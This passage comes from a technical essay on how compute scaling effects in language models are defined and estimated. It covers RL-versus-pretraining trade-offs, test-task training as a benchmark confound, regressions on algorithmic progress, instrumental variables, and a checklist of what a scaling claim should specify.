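L is the pretraining loss, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The rank correlation between the two is 0.99. In the second term, g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

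So pretraining on more text changes both the score the model would have without RL and the effect of RL compute. This means we can't assign each stage a separate effect and add the two.

The best split between pretraining and RL also changes with the size of the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent of total compute as the budget grew. With a small budget, continuing to pretrain worked better because RL on a weak model achieved little. When model size can grow too, the fitted law predicts a smaller rise, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. A scaling recipe therefore has to specify how the RL share changes with the budget, just as it specifies the split between parameters and tokens.

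The results above are for a model's first attempt at each puzzle. Shen and colleagues also measured how many puzzles a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. On that measure, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. They traced this to RL's mixed effect on hard puzzles, where it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before but also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

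The law is a straight-line approximation that breaks down when scores approach their ceiling. Chess is also very different from ordinary language, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They used 14 checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens but only one model size, so the test can't confirm the part of the law about N.

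Model size also matters in RL on existing language models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better for the same RL compute, but the advantage levelled off at the largest sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model can take more training steps with the same compute.

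More pretraining can make the finished model worse, even when it improves the base model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens used 30 per cent more pretraining compute than the one that stopped at 2.3 trillion, and was the better base model. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good responses), it was worse than the 2.3-trillion version and only about as good as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

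This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' results, in which better pretrained models stayed ahead after RL. The amount of pretraining may explain some of the difference. Their mathematics model stopped at 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B got worse somewhere between 2,300 and 3,000. But *EvoLM* (2025) reports diminishing returns, and possibly a decline, for 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on at most 320 tokens per parameter before both fine-tuning and RL. The point at which more pretraining stops helping probably depends on the post-training that follows.

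### Preparing for the test

A little task-specific training can also distort comparisons of pretraining compute. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6ND and compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after.

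At equal compute, the newer models were well ahead. Then the team fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the lead disappeared:

| Difference at equal pretraining compute | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models minus older ones, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
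| Older models with one pass of fine-tuning minus the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The differences in the second row aren't statistically significant. The third row shows that fine-tuning alone could produce a lead like that of the newer models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models had mostly trained more on the test task. Some developers had added instructions and answers to the pretraining text, or had chosen their data by checking which mixtures did well on benchmarks, so the finding doesn't imply that they had leaked the test questions. The 6ND rule counts such text at the same rate as any other, so the compute estimate doesn't reflect the extra preparation.

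Including post-training compute in the total would barely change it. For a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, one pass through the mathematics problems takes about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining compute. Yet a FLOP used to train on the test task can raise the score thousands of times more than a FLOP used on general text, so the total is far from weighting compute in proportion to its effect.

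The adjustment also reduced the field's apparent progress since November 2023, about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Progress here is measured by the best score at each level of compute.

### Ability or adaptability?

One can object that fine-tuning every model changes the question, because someone who uses a model as released gets the 19 extra points on GSM8K, whatever their cause. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach an older model some mathematics. If so, equal scores afterwards don't show that the models were equally good at mathematics before.

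In later work, two of the three researchers accept much of the first point. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls performance after fine-tuning "model potential" and reserves direct testing for models that people will use as they are. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) describes model potential as how well a model adapts. Performance after fine-tuning and performance under direct testing are different estimands, and more pretraining compute can affect them differently.

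The evidence on whether fine-tuning teaches ability or only familiarity is better for MMLU than for GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions without any training. When they removed the list of options from the prompt and scored models by the probability assigned to each answer, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points. When they turned two other benchmarks into multiple-choice tests, the newer models, which had no clear lead on the originals, led by 11 to 12 points. So the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily have more knowledge. There is no such test for GSM8K, where the fine-tuning was also much heavier.

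In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried a lighter preparation for mathematics. Each model first gets RL on a single problem with a known answer. It then gets RL on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer. This provides so little outside information that the model can't learn much mathematics beyond what it could already nearly do.

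The reported scores of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points above the base model's. The gap almost disappeared once every model received the same preparation, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead. Distillation may therefore pass on something the base model lacks, yet the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

Researchers who give every model the same fine-tuning still have to choose the data, and that choice can change the results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. A researcher who adjusts for fine-tuning therefore has to specify it as carefully as the compute.

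### Equal loss doesn't mean equal scores

The two 100-billion-parameter models in the example above had the same pretraining, so they had the same pretraining loss, apart from random variation. What the second developer did afterwards matters for forecasting benchmark scores but not for forecasting that loss. Treatment-variation irrelevance can therefore hold for one outcome and fail for another, even for the same models and compute. Pretraining data can also change scores without changing the general loss, as with the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models.

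Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on 24 benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for the models as released and 0.74 after equal fine-tuning. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning predicted the later benchmark rankings even better, with an agreement of 0.78.

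Equal preparation therefore makes pretraining loss a much better guide to scores. It works less well for models that have already been instruction-tuned, where the same agreement was only 0.51. Instruction tuning makes a model's answers more useful but makes it worse at predicting general text, so the model's loss no longer reflects only what it learned in pretraining.

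## What do regressions across published models estimate?

Many forecasts rely on regressions across published models, usually with extra terms for release date or developer. These regressions estimate both the effect of compute and progress in training recipes. If a regression attributes an improvement to the wrong one, that estimate will be too high and the other too low.

### Adding the year to the loss law

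The estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient comes from such a regression. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two standard sources of test text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law and assumed that parameters and tokens both become more useful at a constant yearly rate:

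L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. One year of progress shrinks the parameter term as much as multiplying the parameters N by e^(a/α) would, and the data term as much as multiplying the tokens D by e^(b/β) would. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the yearly rate a/α + b/β.

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The rate is therefore 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, so effective compute doubles in just under nine months. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is 8.4 months, the median over many resampled versions of the data, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

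Almost all of this progress comes from the data term, but neither a nor b is significantly different from zero on its own. Across resampled fits, a tends to be lower when b is higher, so the regression estimates the total rate more precisely than either of its two parts.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated this rate to get the 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

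Better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. König and colleagues call calendar time a prominent confounder for this reason. Including the year in the equation removes the confounding only if training recipes improve smoothly, at the same rate for everyone and by the same factor at every scale. The last condition is doubtful, since Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better algorithms at only about 20-fold for a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

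### Developers know how good their recipes are

The equation also gives every developer in a given year the same recipe quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ in recipe quality and choose their compute after learning how well their own methods work, for instance from small experiments. Recipe quality then affects both compute and loss, so it is an unobserved confounder.

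To work out the bias, Whitfill simplifies the loss law by dropping the floor and assuming a model so large that the parameter term vanishes. The true relationship is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε measures how much better a developer's recipe is than the average for its year. The researcher fits the same equation without ε. Let κ be the slope of ε on ln D among models from the same year, g the yearly growth in ln D, and p = b/β the true rate of progress. With a large enough sample, Whitfill's results come to:

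- The estimated effect of data is β(1 + κ).
- The estimated effect of a year is b − βκg.
- The estimated rate of progress is (p − κg)/(1 + κ).

If developers with better recipes also use more data, κ is positive. The researcher then attributes some of the recipes' effect to the data, and so overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates the rate of progress. If κ is between −1 and 0, both errors are reversed.

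Whitfill sees arguments for both a positive and a negative κ. Firms that are good at collecting data may also be good at algorithms, which would make κ positive. But a firm with much better algorithms could have the leading model with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for more data, which would make κ negative.

In a simulation, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, made up the recipe qualities, and set true progress at 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated progress at 16.5 per cent a year when quality and log dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5.

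The formula above reproduces both results if datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year and κ is about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other. A κ of 0.25 means that a developer with twice the data also has a recipe worth about 19 per cent more tokens. Changing the sign of κ changes estimated progress more than fivefold, even though 19 per cent doesn't seem like a large difference between developers. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much recipe quality varies in the simulation.

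### Does selection explain a ninefold gap?

The only evidence about the size of the real bias comes from comparing exponents. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled sweeps, where every run uses the same recipe, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If selection made β nine times too small and did not affect b, then b/β, and so the published rate of progress, would be nine times too large. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

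Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it should distort b as well. Turning 0.37 into 0.04 requires a κ of −0.89, which by the second formula would also add 0.33g to the yearly effect. Ho and colleagues' yearly effect for data is only 0.036, so the true b would have to be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year, and they grew far faster than that. A negative b would mean that recipes got worse every year. Although this calculation uses Whitfill's simplified equation, some other cause must surely contribute to the gap.

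The loss floor is one possible explanation for the gap. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor, so its exponents describe the whole loss and come out lower, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Under the 2024 refit, 1 per cent more tokens would cut the total loss of a model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens by only 0.11 per cent. Leaving out the floor shrinks β and b by about the same proportion, so it explains part of the gap without much affecting b/β, the estimated rate of progress.

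Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight, because versions of their equation with a floor produced similar exponents. But they say they can't estimate the floor well from their data, so the similar exponents aren't strong evidence against the explanation. They prefer to attribute the gap to the range of compute in their data. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the curves from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes.

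The factor of nine is therefore probably too high, but the objection still holds because nobody has measured κ. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, one of the 2024 paper's two first authors, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Published observational estimates of progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

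### Slopes within one family

One way to avoid this confounding is to estimate the compute slope only from models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b now stands for recipe quality. They estimated k within a family of models, used it to calculate b for every model, and measured how quickly b rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

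Three families had enough data:

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The frontier models are the same in every row. When k is lower, compute explains less of their improvement, so more of it is attributed to recipes. Each slope comes from only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. The average slope gives a sixfold fall each year.

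More models per family would make the estimate of k more precise, but k would still measure the effect of only one way of adding compute. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the slope for that family measures the effect of adding parameters. According to the 2024 refit, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters at 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.100 nats, while training the 7-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens lowers it by only 0.038.

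### A separate conversion rate for each family

Observational scaling laws don't require families to share a slope. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that every model has a position in a small space of capabilities, and that families differ only in how they turn compute into capability. For a model m in family f, the assumptions are

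capability: S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

performance on a new task, in log-odds: β · S_m + α

The subscript f appears only in the first line, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the new task, no matter how much compute each used.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyses scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Three dimensions explained about 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 per cent. Within each family, this first dimension rose almost linearly with log compute, but the rate differed greatly between families. It rose by 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for OPT, an early open family from Meta, by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.58 for CodeLlama.

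Ruan and colleagues use the capability scores to predict large models' performance on hard tasks from weaker models' results. In one test, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Such predictions don't require an estimate of compute's effect, so confounding between compute and recipe does them little harm. They also work for models whose developers don't disclose their compute.

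A forecaster who starts from a compute budget still has to choose a model family. Ruan and colleagues express a model's capability as the number of FLOP a reference family, usually Llama 2, would need to match it. As with effective compute, the result depends on the reference. By the slopes above, a rise of 0.26 on the first dimension corresponds to about three times as much compute for Llama 2 and 100 times as much for OPT.

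A regression that pools the families with one slope would average over these differences. The mean of the twelve slopes that Ruan and colleagues plot is 0.29, and only two families have slopes within 0.05 of it. König and colleagues warn about this problem. Adding families makes the average more precise, but it may not apply to the recipe someone plans to use. Estimating how the effect varies with the recipe takes more data on each family, but most families have only a handful of model sizes.

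*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a curve through a high quantile, rather than the average, of the scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. It uses a high quantile instead of the maximum because every family has outliers. The curve shows roughly what scores a given budget has been enough to reach, though the paper notes that the true limit may be higher if a rare recipe consistently does better. The slope of the curve doesn't measure the effect of compute on any one recipe, because the best models at 10²² FLOP and at 10²⁴ FLOP may have been trained very differently.

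### One slope for 809 models

The largest of these regressions has separate terms for developers as well as dates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent and 1 for a score of 73 per cent. The regression is

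log-odds = constant + slope × log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

The first of the three periods lasts a year and the other two last nine months each. Ten major developers have their own terms, and the rest fall into three groups based on their models' average compute.

The estimated slope is 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.19. A rise of 0.79 corresponds to an increase in score from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent.

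Mertens and colleagues convert the other terms into compute by dividing them by the slope, 0.79. The last period's term is 0.69 higher than the first's, so the average model became 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times more efficient. By this calculation, Microsoft's models are about 60 times more efficient than those of small developers, and DeepSeek's are 2.3 times more efficient.

The residuals also vary a lot. After adjustment for period and developer, the 90th-percentile model among the major developers' models is 41 times more efficient than the 10th-percentile one. The difference in log-odds is 0.79 × log₁₀ 41, or about 1.27. So if one model scores 30 per cent, another with the same developer, period and compute could score 60 per cent.

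We would expect such a spread if compute has many versions. Mertens and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, specialisation and experimentation as causes. Post-training probably explains much of the variation across the whole dataset, because 770 of the entries derive from only 211 base models. Each derived entry is assigned its base model's token count, so models with the same base have the same recorded compute, whatever post-training they received. Errors in the compute figures also contribute to the residuals, and for some large proprietary models the only available figures are an outside website's estimates.

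The factor of 41 also depends on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for models below the median and 0.47 for those above it. A difference of 1.27 in log-odds is equivalent to 14 times more compute at the first slope and about 530 times more at the second. The log-odds figure is therefore a safer description of the spread than the compute factor.

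Compute may really do less for large models, or developers may put their best recipes into small ones, for example by training them on a larger model's answers. The regression can't distinguish these explanations. In the second case, κ is negative within developers and the estimated slopes are too low. The developer terms don't correct this, because they remove only the differences in recipe quality that persist across all of a developer's models.

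### How much of the frontier is compute?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, or by 2.5 in log-odds, and they divide the rise as follows:

| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
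| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times more compute, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, compute alone accounts for 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. The residual is negative because GPT-4.5 did much worse for its compute than the other terms predict.

The 80 to 90 per cent is a share of each model's level of performance, not of the rise. The share is 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on where we start counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if we count from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but counting from 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 per cent. The contribution of 2.9 to the rise doesn't depend on the starting point, which cancels out.

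Compute's share of the rise depends on the slope. With the slope of 0.47 for larger models, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two-thirds. The share also depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. When Mertens and colleagues leave out the models with such estimates, the last frontier model is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 of a rise of 1.8. Compute is the largest contributor in all these versions.

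Compute's contribution is an effect only if a model trained with Llama 2's recipe and GPT-4.5's compute would score 2.9 higher in log-odds than Llama 2. Nobody has trained such a model. The slope comes from models whose developers changed their recipes along with their compute, and the period and developer terms capture only part of those changes. If a developer's larger runs within a period also used better recipes, some of the 2.9 is due to the recipes.

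Whether that matters depends on why larger budgets and better recipes occur together. A larger budget may itself lead to a better recipe, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. A funder who wants to know what a larger budget would achieve should then count the better recipe as part of the answer, as in VanderWeele and Hernán's overall effect. But investors may instead pay for more chips because a laboratory already has a good recipe. Giving another laboratory the same chips would then not give it that recipe, even though the regression slope would be the same as in the first case.

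### Would an outside shock help?

König and colleagues stress that no observational dataset can show by itself that confounding is absent. Adjusting for recipe quality would require measuring it, and developers seldom disclose enough to do that. To address confounding, Whitfill suggests either assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an instrument, which is something outside the developers' control that changes how much compute they use but not how good their algorithms are.

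For example, a power shortage might delay some laboratories' data centres. If the shortage is unrelated to the quality of their recipes, a researcher can compare the delayed laboratories with those that had no delay. Dividing the difference in average loss between the two groups by the difference in average log compute estimates the effect of compute without confounding by recipe quality.

What this estimates for a total follows from Tsao and colleagues' formula. Suppose the instrument changes component j by δⱼ, that component has a weight of αⱼ in the total, and its effect on the outcome is βⱼ. The outcome then changes by the sum of the βⱼδⱼ and the total by the sum of the αⱼδⱼ, so the estimate is

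Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

The β's describe training, and the δ's describe how laboratories respond to this particular shock. An instrument therefore measures the effect of whichever components it moves. In logarithms, compute is the sum of parameters and tokens, each with a weight of 1. The table uses the invented effects from earlier, −0.10 nats per doubling of parameters and −0.02 per doubling of tokens, and the shock in each row doubles compute.

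| How laboratories respond | Doublings of parameters | Doublings of tokens | Estimated effect of doubling compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger models, same text | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Same models, more text | 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| An even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Much bigger models, less text | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.14 |

All the estimates are free of confounding, but they all differ. The last combines the effect of increasing compute with the effect of trading text for parameters, so it is larger than either effect alone.

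When two instruments give different estimates, economists usually conclude that one is invalid or that the two affected different groups of people. Tsao and colleagues add that the estimates can also differ because the treatment is a total of several components, even if everyone would respond identically to each component. They also prove that, in a standard linear model, a total whose components have different effects produces the same data as a single treatment whose instrument also affects the outcome by another route. That other route would make the instrument invalid, and a researcher who sees only the total usually can't rule it out.

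Compute is an easier case when developers publish model size and token count, because the researcher can then see which of them the shock changed. With two shocks that change them in different proportions, the formula gives two equations for the two unknown effects. This still requires that neither shock changes the recipes. Restrictions on chip exports might violate this requirement, because a laboratory that loses access to chips has a strong reason to seek more efficient methods. If it finds them, its loss rises less than it otherwise would, and the researcher underestimates the effect of compute.

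An estimate from a single shock is most useful for predicting the effect of another shock of the same kind. For example, a forecaster could use the effect of past power shortages to predict the effect of next year's, provided laboratories still cut model size and training tokens in the same proportions.

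## What must a study or forecast specify?

A laboratory planning its next run, a funder deciding how much to give, and someone asking about power shortages have different questions, so each needs a different estimand. Four estimands cover most uses of compute curves.

### Four effects of ten times more compute

Let L_r(C) be the average loss of runs that spend a budget of C FLOP according to scaling recipe r. Here r also includes the training recipe and the rule for splitting compute, so repeated runs differ only by random variation.

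The fixed-recipe effect is

L_r(10C) − L_r(C)

A laboratory that has settled on a recipe needs this number, and can check it by training the larger model, as Marin did with Delphi. But the number applies only to that recipe, which may not work at the larger budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, think that newer model designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible. Older designs tended to become unstable or run out of memory as they grew. Text can also run out. OpenWebText, a collection like the one behind GPT-2, has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With ten times more compute, a developer has to repeat the text or find more, and the recipe must specify which.

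The best-known-recipe effect lets the developer choose a different recipe at each budget. If R_t is the set of recipes known at date t, define

M_t(C) = the lowest L_r(C) among all r in R_t

The effect is then M_t(10C) − M_t(C), which is what the most competent developer could gain today from ten times the budget. Unlike Porian and colleagues' ideal curve for the best possible training, M_t leaves out methods that nobody has invented, so it has a definite value at every budget. That value may be unknown, because nobody has tried every known recipe in a large run. Laboratories also keep some recipes secret, so a study must specify whose knowledge counts.

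As long as nobody forgets a recipe, R_t can only grow, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. M_t(C) therefore stays the same or falls over time at every budget. (For the same reason, a legal threshold fixed in FLOP covers better models as recipes improve.) A forecast for a later date s then has two parts:

M_s(10C) − M_t(C) = [M_t(10C) − M_t(C)] + [M_s(10C) − M_t(10C)]

The first bracket is the effect of more compute with today's recipes, and the second is what new recipes will add by date s. Anyone who forecasts the best loss of 2028 by extending a line through the best models of past years is also forecasting the discovery of new recipes, even if the horizontal axis is compute.

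Discoveries lower M_t, but they can either increase or decrease the effect of extra compute. For example, a new recipe that helps only small runs improves results at the small budget, which leaves less to gain from a larger one.

A funder usually can't choose the recipe, and needs the average over the recipes that developers would choose:

Σ p(r | 10C) L_r(10C) − Σ p(r | C) L_r(C)

Here p(r | C) is the probability that a developer would choose recipe r if given the budget C, and each sum runs over all recipes. This is VanderWeele and Hernán's overall effect, and its weakness is that it changes when developers' habits change. The probabilities are also hard to observe, because poor laboratories that became rich might not adopt the recipes that rich laboratories use.

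Pooling data across developers can also hide which developer's trend changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on this index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but that this change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. A forecaster who assumed that the 2024 change applied to all developers would have overestimated Anthropic's progress for a year.

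Someone who can't say which recipe a developer will use can report a range instead, from the smallest to the largest value of

L_r(10C) − L_r(C)

among the recipes in a stated set. A range is enough if the same decision is right at both ends. Its weakness is that the ends depend on the set, and one silly recipe can make the range so wide that it is useless. A researcher might include only recipes in current use, and only plans in which neither parameters nor tokens fall. A range also doesn't say which values inside it are likely.

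### One example, four answers

Two hypothetical training recipes, P and Q, both have a loss floor of 1.8 nats. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above that floor by 30 per cent with P and 40 per cent with Q.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with P (nats) | Loss with Q (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.200 | 2.240 |
| 10²³ | 2.080 | 2.064 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.996 | 1.958 |

Suppose that developers know only P in 2026, and that someone discovers Q in 2027. After the discovery, 20 per cent of developers would choose Q with a budget of 10²² FLOP, and 60 per cent would choose it with 10²³. The effect of going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP is then:

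| Estimand | Calculation | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe P | 2.080 − 2.200 | −0.120 |
| Fixed recipe Q | 2.064 − 2.240 | −0.176 |
| Best known recipe, 2026 | 2.080 − 2.200 | −0.120 |
| Best known recipe, 2027 | 2.064 − 2.200 | −0.136 |
| Average over developers, 2027 | 2.070 − 2.208 | −0.138 |
| Range over P and Q | | −0.176 to −0.120 |

All of these are correct. The average effect is slightly larger than the best-known-recipe effect because some developers with the small budget use Q, the worse recipe at that budget, and so have more to gain. If developers didn't switch recipes as their budgets grew, and 20 per cent used Q at both budgets, the average effect would be −0.131.

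In 2026, a forecaster using P's curve would predict a loss of 2.080 for the best 10²³ FLOP run in 2027. The actual loss would be 2.064, which is 0.016 lower because of the discovery of Q. With only 10²² FLOP, the discovery would not reduce the best achievable loss.

The measured rate of recipe progress depends on the compute budget used to measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, compares two calculations with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the compute-equivalent gain is 3.3. If the company instead used the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 recipe needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain would be 2.5.

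Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of tenfold a year come from the first calculation. A forecast of what better recipes could do with a fixed stock of chips needs the second calculation. Q's gain over P is 1.5 when Q uses 10²³ FLOP and 0.5 when it uses 10²², so whether Q counts as progress depends on the budget.

### What to write down

A claim about the effect of compute needs six items to have one meaning:

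| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The loss on a named text, or the score on a named benchmark, with the allowed tools and length of output | Equal losses can go with very different scores |
| Starting recipe | The size, tokens, data, architecture, optimiser and post-training of the run that gets more compute | Ten times the tokens does more for Gopher than for Chinchilla |
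| Scaling recipe | How each of these changes with the budget, or who chooses and how | Two rules for the same budget give different models |
| Compute total | Which stages, generated data, teachers and failed runs count, and in what unit | One model's total can be 9 × 10²⁴ or 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Range of budgets | The budgets in the data and the budgets in the claim | Some gains grow with scale and others shrink |
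| Date | When the recipes were known or the developers made their choices | Better recipes lower the curve |

The date is part of the definition of the effect under the best known recipe and of the average effect over developers, but for the fixed-recipe effect it only identifies the recipe.

With all six items specified, the claim in the first row of the example would be roughly that raising pretraining compute from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss on a given text by 0.120 nats, for a model trained by recipe P as published in 2026, with parameters and tokens growing in equal proportion. Another laboratory could check this claim, though it is clumsier than "ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.12".

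Many published studies lack even the details someone would need to repeat them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fit a power law. They counted how many papers included each of the following:

| Detail | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
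| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

Fifteen papers don't explain how they count parameters or FLOP. This omission is serious because the counting method can change the fitted exponent, as it did in Pearce and Song's experiment.

The range of budgets is also often narrow. Only 13 of the papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Most papers that report how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a scaling law can be trusted beyond the data it was fitted to.

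They propose a checklist that covers the form of the equation, how the models are trained, how the data are collected and how the curve is fitted. A paper that follows it lets others reproduce its slope. The paper may still not specify the estimand, because a researcher could publish every checkpoint and every line of code and then present the slope as "the effect of compute" for models trained with a different recipe. The starting recipe in the table above is the recipe of the run someone wants to predict, and that run may not be in the study.

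### Does the recipe matter here?

Sometimes the estimands nearly agree and a short description is good enough. Three checks can tell a researcher whether that is so.

The most direct check is to test whether slopes differ by recipe. The smallest useful design trains two recipes at two budgets each and compares the effect of compute between recipes. In the example, the difference is −0.176 − (−0.120) = −0.056 nats. If the losses of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, a difference calculated from four single runs has a standard error of 0.02, so this difference would be distinguishable from noise, but detecting a difference of 0.02 would require repeated runs. With more budgets, researchers can fit the recipes with a common exponent and with separate exponents, then see which fit better predicts a larger run left out of the fitting.

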